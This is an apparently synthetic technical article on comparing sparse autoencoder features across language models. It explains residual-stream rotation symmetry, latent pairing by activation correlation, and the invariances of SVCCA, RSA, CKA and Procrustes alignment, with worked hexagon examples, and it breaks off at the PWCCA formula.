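# Do sparse autoencoder features from different models match up to a rotation? SVCCA and RSA as tests of representational similarity

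## Sparse autoencoder features and the problem of comparing them across models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Ideally each part stands for one feature, a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as text in Korean or the name of a month. SAEs now exist for many models, so researchers can ask whether different models represent the same features. They can't answer this by comparing the raw numbers, because each model has its own coordinates, and two models with identical features could look unrelated. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed that the features of different models are similar up to a rotation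 of the coordinates. If they are right, a suitable transformation might allow tools that rely on feature directions in one model to work in another. The usual example is steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. It begins as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back through another, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has 512 dimensions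 in Pythia-70m, a small open model, and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B.

Single neurons in language models rarely represent just one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are poor units for comparing models because a second model may represent the same four features but spread them over different neurons.

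One proposed explanation is superposition, the encoding of more features than a layer has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, with some interference that does little harm as long as few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a toy network with five features and two dimensions. With dense features, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

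Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write the idea as $y = Az$. Here $z$ lists the values of $n$ features, $y$ is the activation vector, which has fewer than $n$ dimensions, and the columns of $A$ are the feature directions. Two networks can have the same $z$ but different matrices $A$, so their activations differ even though their features are the same. Results from compressed sensing guarantee that $z$ can still be recovered from $y$ if $z$ is sparse enough and $A$ roughly preserves distances between sparse vectors.

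### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a practical attempt at that recovery. Bricken and colleagues applied theirs to the neurons inside a layer, while Lan and colleagues compared SAEs on the residual stream, but the construction is the same. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each latent, a latent being one learned unit of the SAE:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

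$W_e$ is a learned matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either silent or positively active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, with length one, and the decoder directions together form the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts all these parameters to make the following loss small on average:

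$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty, and pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Some later SAEs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ largest latent values and sets the rest to zero. The SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained themselves on Pythia-70m have 32,768 latents, 64 times the number of activation dimensions, and allow 32 of them to be active on each token.

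The loss has no term for meaning or for what the model does with the activations afterwards, so it is an open question whether a latent corresponds to anything the model itself uses. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are composed of features or features are just a convenient description, but they thought that similar features in different models pointed to "some existence beyond individual models". This is partly why cross-model comparisons attract interest.

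### Permutation and rotation

Suppose that someone has an SAE for each of two models and wants to compare the dictionaries. Lan and colleagues separate two obstacles.

The permutation problem arises because the order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary. Swapping two latents, along with their encoder weights, offsets and decoder directions, changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss. Latent 4,017 of one SAE therefore has no special relation to latent 4,017 of another, even if both SAEs were trained on the same model. Some latents may also have no counterpart in the other SAE.

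The rotation problem concerns the coordinates used to write the decoder directions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observed that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes one set of coordinate axes special. To see why, let $Q$ be a rotation, which here means any matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$, including reflections. Such a matrix preserves all lengths and angles. Suppose we replace every stream vector $x$ by $Qx$, multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, and replace each matrix $W$ that reads from it by $WQ^\top$. Every layer then receives the same input as before, because $WQ^\top Qx = Wx$.

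That leaves the normalisation step between layers. One variant, RMSNorm, rescales a vector according to its length, which $Q$ does not change, so normalising and rotating can happen in either order. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) uses this to prove that the rotated network computes exactly the same outputs as the original. Another variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this breaks the symmetry because it treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. *SliceGPT* folds the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, after which its theorem applies.

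Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the invariance on a trained model with a version of RMSNorm. When they multiplied its matrices by a random rotation, the loss, initially about 3.02 nats, changed only slightly, by much less than it does with a new random initialisation. They also found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which should not happen if training favours no particular axes. They tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimizer, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. The axes of a trained model are therefore not completely arbitrary, but an outlier in one model's coordinate 300 still gives no reason to look at coordinate 300 in another.

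A rotation cannot map between spaces of different dimensions, such as those of Pythia-70m (512) and Pythia-160m (768). *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends this approach to models of different widths by using a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns, which places the smaller space inside the larger one and preserves lengths and angles.

Because of the symmetry, a rotation would not change a model's behaviour. But two independently trained networks could easily differ in other ways too, so the symmetry does not show that they are rotated copies of each other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that they are, for models up to the size of Pythia-70m, and that claim needs separate evidence.

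### Pairing latents by activation correlation

The permutation problem calls for a pairing, a list saying which latent of one SAE corresponds to which latent of the other. The common way to make one is to run the same text through both models and record how strongly every latent responds at every token. If $a_i$ is the list of responses of latent $i$ in the first SAE, and $b_j$ that of latent $j$ in the second, their activation correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

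$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i, b_j)}{\sigma(a_i)\,\sigma(b_j)}$$

Each latent in the first SAE is then matched with the latent in the second that it correlates with best. The formula doesn't use decoder directions or stream coordinates, so the two models need not share a basis or even a width. In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues used the same score to compare a Pythia transformer with Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, over a million tokens, and concluded that most features are similar in the two. The models do need to share the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues compare only models with the same tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens).

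The procedure has weaknesses that affect everything built on it. It is not symmetric, because the best partner of latent $i$ may correlate better with some third latent, and several latents can end up with the same partner. *SharedSAE* (2026) points out that the correlations from matching each latent independently are an upper bound on what any one-to-one assignment could achieve. Rare latents are also a problem. Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for the main Gemma comparisons, and a latent that fires once in such a sample correlates perfectly with any latent that fires only at the same token, whatever the two respond to elsewhere. *SharedSAE* requires both latents in a pair to fire at least ten times.

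Lan and colleagues instead filter their pairs, discarding those whose strongest tokens are punctuation, spaces or padding and keeping only pairs that share at least one keyword among their top five tokens. In their main results they also remove cases where several latents were matched to the same partner. This leaves between 10% and 30% of the pairs, typically about 20%. Their hypothesis is therefore about parts of the two dictionaries, and they say they do not expect the whole feature spaces to be alike.

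### Rotating the stream and rotating the latents

The word "rotation" can refer to two operations on an SAE, and only one of them leaves the latents' activations unchanged. That operation rotates the residual stream and the whole dictionary together, so every activation vector $x$ becomes $Qx$ and every decoder direction $d_i$ becomes $Qd_i$. If the encoder matrix also changes to $W_eQ^\top$ and the offset $b_d$ to $Qb_d$, each latent fires on the same tokens and with the same strength as before. For example, a latent for Korean text still fires on Korean text, although its direction has new coordinates. The reconstruction error is unchanged because $Q$ preserves lengths, and the sparsity penalty is unchanged because the latent values are.

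A rotation can also act on the list of latent values and mix the latents with one another. If the decoder changes to compensate, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ again stays the same, but the latents change. Suppose one latent stands for cats and another for cars. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with a latent proportional to "cat plus car" and one proportional to "cat minus car". Elhage, Hume and colleagues use this pair to explain what a feature is: cat and car are features, while the sum and the difference seem to be mixtures of features.

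A random rotation of the latent values also destroys their sparsity. If a single latent out of 32,768 is active with value 1, the rotation spreads that 1 over practically all of them, and the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to roughly 144. About half of the new values are negative, which a ReLU cannot produce. Only rotations that reorder the latents keep every possible list of non-negative latent values non-negative. In line with this, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats sparse features as fixed up to a permutation and takes the best correlation over all permutations.

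A test of whether features match up to a rotation must allow any rotation $Q$ of the residual stream while keeping the pairing between latents fixed. Lan and colleagues put each model's decoder directions into a matrix with one row per latent, ordered so that paired latents occupy the same row. They then compare the matrices with SVCCA and RSA, two similarity scores that do not change when either set of directions rotates as a whole.

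### What it would mean for features to match

Such comparisons are based on the universality hypothesis, which Wang and colleagues describe as the idea that different networks "may converge to implement similar algorithms on similar tasks". Lan and colleagues distinguish a strong form from a weak one, following Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda. Strong universality is the claim that models trained in similar ways develop the same features and the same circuits (the computations that connect features). Weak universality is the claim only that models learn similar functions or principles, though their implementations may vary considerably.

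Lan and colleagues place their work nearer the weak form and call their hypothesis analogous feature universality. They propose that even if SAEs on different models learn different feature representations, the spaces that the features span are similar under rotation-invariant transformations. A dictionary of 32,768 directions in 512 dimensions will normally span the entire residual stream, so in the literal sense of "span", any two full dictionaries for equally wide models span the same kind of space. The substantive claim is therefore about how the paired directions are arranged relative to one another.

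In the toy pentagon of five features in two dimensions, the arrangement can vary while the features stay the same. A second network might store the same features as the same pentagon turned by 30 degrees, and a rotation then takes each direction to its partner. If it stores them as a pentagon stretched along one axis, a linear map can still match the directions but a rotation cannot, because the angles have changed. It might also keep the original pentagon but exchange two neighbouring features. The other three directions stay where they were, so any linear map that matches them must leave the whole plane unchanged and therefore cannot match the exchanged pair. Activation correlation could pair the features perfectly in all three cases, but a match up to a rotation also requires the angles between them to agree.

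Convergence, strictly speaking, is the further claim that models grow more alike as they get larger or train for longer. Lan and colleagues attribute a finding of this kind, for vision and language models, to Minyoung Huh and co-authors. Lan and colleagues state that they do not make the claim themselves, although their abstract describes the universality hypothesis in terms of models that "converge". Comparing two finished models measures their similarity at only one point. Showing that similarity is growing would require repeating the measurement across model sizes or successive checkpoints of the same training runs.

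## What SVCCA and RSA can detect: the mathematics

Let $X$ be the matrix of decoder directions for $n$ latents from one model, one direction per row, and let $Y$ be the matrix for their partners in the other model. Rotating the residual stream turns $X$ into $XR$, where $R^\top R = I$. The two sets match up to a rotation if $Y = XR$ for some such $R$. In practice, we test how nearly this holds.

Similarity measures differ in which transformations leave their scores unchanged. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) orders the main measures by the alignment they allow: a reordering of the columns, a rotation, or any invertible linear map. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that such invariances form a hierarchy. Every reordering is a rotation and every rotation is an invertible linear map, so a score that no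 invertible linear map can change is also unchanged by rotation. However, such a score can be perfect even when no rotation relates the two sets of features. This matters for SVCCA, which is built on such a measure.

### Procrustes alignment

The most direct test is to look for the rotation itself. Procrustes alignment finds the $R$ that brings $X$ closest to $Y$, measured by the sum of squared differences between their entries:

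$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert XR - Y \rVert_F^2$$

Expanding the square gives $\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X^\top Y)$, in which only the last term depends on $R$. The solution uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a rotation times a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values, times another rotation. Here $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$, and the trace becomes

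$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma Z) = \sum_i \sigma_i z_{ii}, \qquad Z = V^\top R^\top U$$

$Z$ is a product of rotations, so it is also a rotation, and none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore largest when $Z$ is the identity, which happens at $R = UV^\top$. Williams and colleagues credit this result to Schönemann.

Dividing the maximum by the sizes of the two matrices turns it into a score:

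$$s_{\mathrm{Proc}} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

The score is 1 exactly when $Y$ is a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of $X$. If all directions have length one, the score is the average cosine between each rotated direction and its partner. When the two streams have different widths, Williams and colleagues pad the narrower matrix with zeros or first reduce both to a common dimension. They also subtract the column means before aligning, so a constant offset between the two sets does not affect the score.

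### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) also starts by subtracting the column means. It then looks for weight vectors $a$ and $b$ for which the lists $Xa$ and $Yb$ correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\, Yb)$$

CCA takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of each decoder direction, using the same weights for every feature in a model. This gives one list per model, with one number per feature. The first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$, is the highest correlation between the two lists that any choice of weights can produce. CCA then repeats the search among weighted sums that are uncorrelated with those already found, until there are as many correlations as the narrower matrix has dimensions. Researchers usually report the average of all the $\rho_i$.

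Suppose that $Y = XA$ for some invertible matrix $A$. Any combination $Xa$ of the columns of $X$ is also a combination of the columns of $Y$, because $Xa = Y(A^{-1}a)$. CCA therefore searches the same set of combinations on both sides, so every canonical correlation is 1, and so is their average. This holds whether $A$ is a rotation, a hundredfold stretch along one axis, or a shear that brings perpendicular directions closer together. Conversely, if two sets have the same width, vary in every dimension and have canonical correlations that all equal 1, some linear map plus an offset takes one to the other. A perfect CCA score thus establishes a linear relation, but not that the relation preserves lengths or angles.

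Williams and colleagues show that CCA discards information about lengths and angles because it in effect whitens each matrix before comparing them. Whitening replaces $X$ by $X(X^\top X)^{-1/2}$, which removes any stretching by giving the cloud of points the same variance in every direction. CCA is therefore Procrustes alignment applied to the two whitened matrices, and the canonical correlations are the singular values that this alignment produces. Williams and colleagues also define a family of measures that whiten partially, with a parameter $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ gives CCA, $\alpha = 1$ gives Procrustes alignment, and intermediate values penalise stretching to some degree.

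Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore stretching. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) attributes one argument in favour to the inventors of SVCCA. They argue that the next layer of a network can undo any invertible linear map by absorbing its inverse into its weights, so the map has no effect on what the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such maps still affect training. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes what it learns. Rotating the activations leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged if the initial weights have no preferred direction. Kornblith and colleagues add that separately trained networks have similar large principal components, but a linearly invariant measure gives two networks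 the same score whether they agree only in these components or only in the small ones.

The right similarity measure for SAE features depends on the claim being tested. Any linear map that can be estimated from data may be enough for moving steering vectors between models, but the claim that features match up to a rotation excludes most linear maps. CCA cannot distinguish a rotation from any other invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that when the data have no more rows than dimensions, any measure invariant to invertible linear maps gives the same score to every full-rank representation, so CCA is uninformative in that case.

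### What truncation adds in SVCCA

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis because plain CCA gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as any other. In the paper's example, a set of variables $A$ has 50 dimensions. Sets $B$ and $C$ each have 200, of which 50 match $A$ perfectly. The other 150 are noise in $B$, but in $C$ they carry useful information that $A$ lacks. CCA gives the same result for $A$ and $B$ as for $A$ and $C$, although $A$ captures everything of value in $B$ and only part of what is useful in $C$.

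SVCCA has two steps. The first decomposes the centred matrix as $X = USV^\top$ and keeps the leading columns of $U$, then does the same for $Y$. The original version keeps enough columns to account for 99% of the variance. The second step applies CCA to the retained columns and averages the correlations. The cut-off is somewhat ambiguous because the formula in the appendix by Raghu and colleagues adds up singular values, whereas variance is proportional to their squares. A rule based on squares generally keeps fewer directions. Google's accompanying code, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), computes plain CCA in its main script and presents SVCCA as an example in its tutorials.

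The truncation makes SVCCA invariant to fewer transformations than CCA. A rotation turns $X = USV^\top$ into $XR = US(R^\top V)^\top$, with the same $U$ and the same singular values. Uniform scaling multiplies every singular value by the same number, preserving their proportions. In both cases SVCCA keeps the same columns of $U$ and returns the same score. A general linear map changes both $U$ and the proportions, so SVCCA may discard different directions. Kornblith and colleagues list SVCCA as invariant to linear maps only "if same subspace kept".

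As an extreme case, let $a$ and $b$ be two uncorrelated lists of numbers with equal variance. Let $X$ have the columns $100a$ and $b$, and let $Y$ have the columns $a$ and $100b$. An invertible linear map relates $X$ and $Y$, so CCA gives 1. SVCCA keeps only $a$ from $X$ and only $b$ from $Y$, so it gives 0. Much milder changes are probably more typical. Raghu and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each neuron separately, only slightly lowered the nearly perfect SVCCA score between neighbouring layers.

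SVCCA is thus exactly invariant to rotation, uniform scaling and a common offset, and approximately invariant to any linear map that does not push important directions below the cut-off. We would expect a high score whether features matched up to a rotation or only up to a moderate stretch.

### RSA and the Gram matrix

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions that have no neurons in common. It never aligns the two spaces. For each set separately, it computes the distance between every pair of rows:

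$$D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

This gives $n(n-1)/2$ distances for $X$ and as many for $Y$. RSA then correlates the two lists, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. For decoder directions, the score is high if features that lie close together in one model are matched to features that lie close together in the other.

With Euclidean distance, the RSA score is invariant to rotation, translation and uniform scaling. A rotation preserves the length of $x_i - x_j$, and an offset added to every row cancels in the subtraction. Uniform scaling multiplies all the distances by the same factor, which does not change any correlation coefficient. Stretching one axis, however, lengthens some distances more than others, so the score generally falls.

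The Gram matrix $G_X = XX^\top$, the table of inner products between all pairs of rows, makes the comparison with CCA exact. Two sets of vectors in the same space have equal Gram matrices if and only if a rotation relates them. If $Y = XR$ for a rotation $R$, then $YY^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Conversely, suppose the Gram matrices are equal, and define a map that sends each $x_i$ to $y_i$ and each combination $\sum_i c_i x_i$ to $\sum_i c_i y_i$. The two combinations have squared lengths $c^\top G_X c$ and $c^\top G_Y c$, which are equal, so the map preserves lengths. It is also well defined, because if two combinations of the $x_i$ give the same vector, their difference has length zero, and so does the corresponding difference among the $y_i$. A linear map that preserves lengths on the span of the $x_i$ extends to a rotation of the whole space by pairing up perpendicular axes in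 the remaining dimensions.

Distances carry almost the same information, because $\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = G_{ii} + G_{jj} - 2G_{ij}$. For decoder directions of length one this simplifies to

$$\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x_i \cdot x_j$$

Two dictionaries of unit vectors have the same distances exactly when they have the same Gram matrix, and so exactly when they match up to a rotation. A general linear map $A$ produces the Gram matrix $X(AA^\top)X^\top$. If the features span the whole stream, this equals $XX^\top$ only when $AA^\top = I$, that is, when $A$ is a rotation. The factor $AA^\top$ does not affect CCA, but it does affect the distances that RSA compares, so RSA is the stricter test in this respect.

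RSA is only strict up to a point, because it reduces the distances to a correlation. If a rotation relates two sets, all the distances agree and the Spearman score is 1, so a score of 1 is necessary for an exact match, but it is not sufficient. For example, three directions in the plane at 0, 10 and 40 degrees have a Spearman score of 1 with another three at 0, 20 and 90 degrees, because in both sets the first two directions are the closest pair and the outer two are the most distant. Yet the angles between the directions differ by a factor of two or more. A score of 1 does not even guarantee a linear relation. The points 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line have their distances in the same order as the points 0, 1, 4 and 13, but no scaling and offset maps one set to the other, and their canonical correlation is 0.992 instead of 1.

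A related measure closes this gap. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks, subtracts the column means and then compares the Gram matrices themselves:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_X G_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_X^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_Y^2)}}$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors, so it equals 1 only if one table is a multiple of the other. In that case, by the argument above, the two sets differ by at most a rotation, a uniform scaling and an offset.

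### Pearson distance is not rotation-invariant

Some versions of RSA measure how different two rows are by one minus their Pearson correlation, in place of Euclidean distance. This looks like a minor variation, but it destroys the invariance. The vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ have a Pearson correlation of $-0.5$. A rotation by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two coordinates turns them into

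$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1,0)$$

up to the order and sign of the vectors, and the Pearson correlation of these two is 0. The angle between them is 90 degrees in both cases.

Pearson correlation is not rotation-invariant because it subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates. This removes the vector's component along $(1,\dots,1)$, and a rotation moves other components into that direction. LayerNorm does not commute with rotations for the same reason. Cosine similarity is rotation-invariant because it does not subtract the mean. The difference between the two measures may be small in a wide residual stream, since a randomly oriented vector in 512 dimensions has on average only 1/512 of its squared length along the removed direction. The effect would be larger for a dictionary whose directions share a large component along $(1,\dots,1)$.

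This matters for the main experiment because Lan and colleagues describe the step inconsistently. They write in the same sentence that the inner similarity function uses Pearson correlation and that they compute Euclidean distances. Only the Euclidean version has the invariance their argument needs.

### Six features in the plane

A small example shows how far the measures can diverge. Take six features whose directions point to the corners of a regular hexagon, at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. Among their 15 pairwise distances, six equal 1, six equal $\sqrt3$ and three equal 2. The second set of features is a changed copy of the first, and there are four versions of it:

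- rotated by 90 degrees;
- stretched by a factor of three along the horizontal axis;
- unchanged, except that the features at 0 and 60 degrees have exchanged partners;
- unchanged, except that all six have new partners, with the features listed above now paired with those at 60, 300, 180, 0, 120 and 240 degrees respectively.

The table gives the average cosine between partners without alignment, the Procrustes score, the mean canonical correlation, and Spearman RSA on Euclidean distances, with tied distances assigned their average rank. SVCCA gives the same result as CCA in every row because every direction has enough variance to meet the cut-off.

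| Second set | Cosine | Procrustes | CCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stretched threefold | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Two partners exchanged | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| All partners shuffled | −0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.50 |

The rotation leaves every direction perpendicular to its partner, so a direct comparison finds nothing in common between two sets that are geometrically identical.

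Stretching has nearly the opposite effect. Most directions move by 30 degrees or less, so the raw cosine stays high, and the CCA score does not change. RSA drops because the order of the distances changes. The distance between the features at 60 and 120 degrees grows from 1 to 3, while the distance between those at 60 and 300 degrees stays at $\sqrt3$, so the closer pair becomes the more distant one. The Procrustes score falls much less, from 1 to 0.89, so a middling RSA score alone does not mean that a rotation fits badly.

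An SAE whose decoder directions have length one could not store the stretched set unchanged. Rescaling each direction to length one leaves them at 0, 30, 150, 180, 210 and 330 degrees. Because the scaling factors differ, the relation to the original hexagon is no longer exactly linear, and CCA gives 0.98 and RSA 0.86. So for unit-length dictionaries, a linear relation between the streams brings CCA close to 1, but not necessarily to exactly 1.

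In the last two rows of the table, the geometry is unchanged and only the pairing is wrong. For a single exchange, the matrix $X^\top Y/3$ has singular values 1 and 2/3, whose mean is the CCA score of 0.83. One of the two canonical correlations is still perfect because the exchange moves the two features along a single direction and leaves the perpendicular coordinate of every feature unchanged. The RSA score falls further, to 0.54, because eight of the 15 distances change. This is not far from the 0.64 for the stretched set, so a moderate RSA score could reflect distorted geometry, a few wrong pairs, or both. The CCA score distinguishes the two cases here, but only because each problem occurs on its own.

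The complete shuffle disrupts the pairing more than a typical shuffle does. Averaged over all 720 pairings of the six features, the mean squared canonical correlation is 0.4, because there are only six points in two dimensions. A CCA score therefore means little without the chance level, the score that random pairings of the same features would reach.

### Features as rows and inputs as rows

So far, the rows have been features. In most earlier work on representational similarity, the rows were inputs, such as images or tokens, and the columns were neurons. Both networks receive the same inputs, so the rows correspond from the start. Lan and colleagues present using features as rows as the main difference between their approach and previous studies. They point out that their scores depend on how the rows are paired but not on the order of the columns.

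The same formulas test different things when applied to decoder matrices and to latent activations. Multiplying a decoder matrix from the right by a rotation only changes the coordinates of the residual stream. Let $F$ be the matrix of an SAE's latent activations, with one row per token and one column per latent. Multiplying $F$ from the right by a rotation $Q$ mixes the latents, as in the earlier example of cats and cars. The distances between tokens stay the same, the columns of $FQ$ span the same space as those of $F$, and Procrustes alignment recovers $Q$ exactly, so CCA, RSA, CKA and the Procrustes score between $F$ and $FQ$ are all 1.

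Two sets of latents can score perfectly on every rotation-invariant measure even when no individual latents match. Suppose 1,024 latents are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a rotation $Q$ turns them into new latents. The correlation between old latent $i$ and new latent $j$ is then the entry $Q_{ij}$. In some rotations of this size, every entry is $\pm 1/32$. Each new latent then has a correlation of only about 0.03 in absolute value with each old one, so someone inspecting the new latents would not recognise any of the old features.

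Raghu and colleagues designed SVCCA with this property in mind. They treat a layer as the subspace spanned by its neurons' responses, and they note that the method does not favor representations aligned with individual neurons. In their introductory example, they trained two small networks on the same regression task from different random starting points. The networks' most active neurons looked unrelated, but their leading SVCCA directions were almost identical. They also found that, in a layer of 512 neurons trained on small images, 25 SVCCA directions preserved nearly all the accuracy, while it took many more neurons to do the same, whether chosen at random or for high activity. Disregarding the neuron axes is an advantage when information is spread over many neurons, but it is a serious drawback for comparing SAE latent activations, because the purpose of an SAE is to supply meaningful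 axes.

### Measures that respect the axes

The remedy is a measure that allows the columns to change places but not to mix. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, study such measures for neurons, on the grounds that the responses of single neurons may be reproducible across networks even though their numbering is arbitrary. For two networks of equal size, they replace the rotation in the Procrustes problem by a permutation $P$:

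$$d(X,Y) = \min_{P} \lVert X - YP \rVert_F$$

Here the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are inputs and the columns are units. Even small networks have too many permutations to check one by one, but finding the best one is a standard assignment problem, which known algorithms solve in time proportional to the cube of the number of units. If the columns have mean zero and length one, the best permutation also maximises the average correlation between matched units.

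Dictionaries often differ in size, and then no one-to-one assignment covers both. Khosla and Williams therefore let each unit divide its weight among several partners. With $N_x$ units in one network and $N_y$ in the other, the soft matching score is

$$s(X,Y) = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i, y_j)$$

where the entries of $P$ are non-negative, each row of $P$ sums to $1/N_x$ and each column to $1/N_y$. The constraints force every unit on both sides to take part with equal weight. When the sizes are equal, the best $P$ is an ordinary one-to-one matching and the score is the average correlation of the matched units. For the 1,024 scrambled latents above, the score is about 0.03, where the rotation-invariant measures all gave 1.

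Khosla and Williams contrast this with semi-matching, which pairs each unit of one network with the most similar unit in the other, as in the initial pairing by Lan and colleagues. Semi-matching is asymmetric, and it favours large networks because a network with many units is likely to contain something similar to any given unit. Khosla and Williams give the example of two networks of three units each that have nothing in common, and a third network of six units. Semi-matching gives 0 for the two small networks, but 1 for each of them against the large one. If the large network consists of copies of all six small-network units, soft matching gives 0.5 in both comparisons, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart. For SAEs, a high average correlation between latents and their best partners may therefore partly reflect the width of the dictionary that supplies the partners.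 In their main results, Lan and colleagues remove the cases where several latents are paired with the same partner, but this does not count the latents that were never selected as partners.

The axis-sensitive measures are suited to activations, not to the columns of a decoder matrix. Those columns correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, so two models whose features match perfectly up to a rotation could score close to zero.

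## Tests of the measures on cases with known answers

The mathematics determines which transformations leave a score unchanged, but not how the measures behave on noisy, limited data. Researchers test this on cases where they already know the answer. Some construct two representations that differ by a known transformation, while others take trained networks and assume that certain layers should be similar. The main tests date from 2017 to 2024. They compare activations, with inputs as rows, so they apply to decoder directions only by analogy.

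### Planted rotations and planted noise

Raghu and colleagues ran the simplest test when they introduced SVCCA. They took three highly active neurons from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and permuted, rotated and scaled their responses. The results no longer resembled the original signals, but CCA recovered them.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, tested CCA on a small recurrent network with no inputs, which updated its hidden state at each step by multiplying it by a fixed random rotation. They ran the network 1,000 times from random starting states and compared the states at each step with those at the last step. All the steps were equivalent under CCA, while cosine and Euclidean distance largely did not detect the relation. Morcos et al. then added a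 nonlinear term to the update, weighted up to 100 times as heavily as the rotation. The steps were still similar under CCA, although no rotation or other linear map related them exactly.

The same paper is better known for its treatment of noise. Morcos and colleagues compared layers during training with their final versions. Many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off, so the corresponding directions seemed to contribute little to the task. To check this, they took the 100 directions that had settled most by the middle of training and the 100 that had settled least. The first group stayed stable for the rest of training, while the second quickly became uncorrelated with later versions of the layer. Averaging all canonical correlations gives both groups equal weight, so it tends to underestimate how much two networks share.

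Morcos and colleagues tested the measures on 200 artificial neurons with 2,000 data points each. Between 20 and 199 of the neurons carried a signal, and the rest carried weaker noise. For the second representation they rotated the signal and drew fresh noise, so the two representations always shared the whole signal. With 20 signal neurons, 20 of the 200 canonical correlations equal 1, and the other 180 arise by chance and average about 0.26. The plain mean is therefore only about 0.33. SVCCA did better than the plain mean but still underestimated the shared structure. One likely reason is that it keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. With 20 signal neurons, noise makes up at least 8% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps most of the noise.

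Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$$

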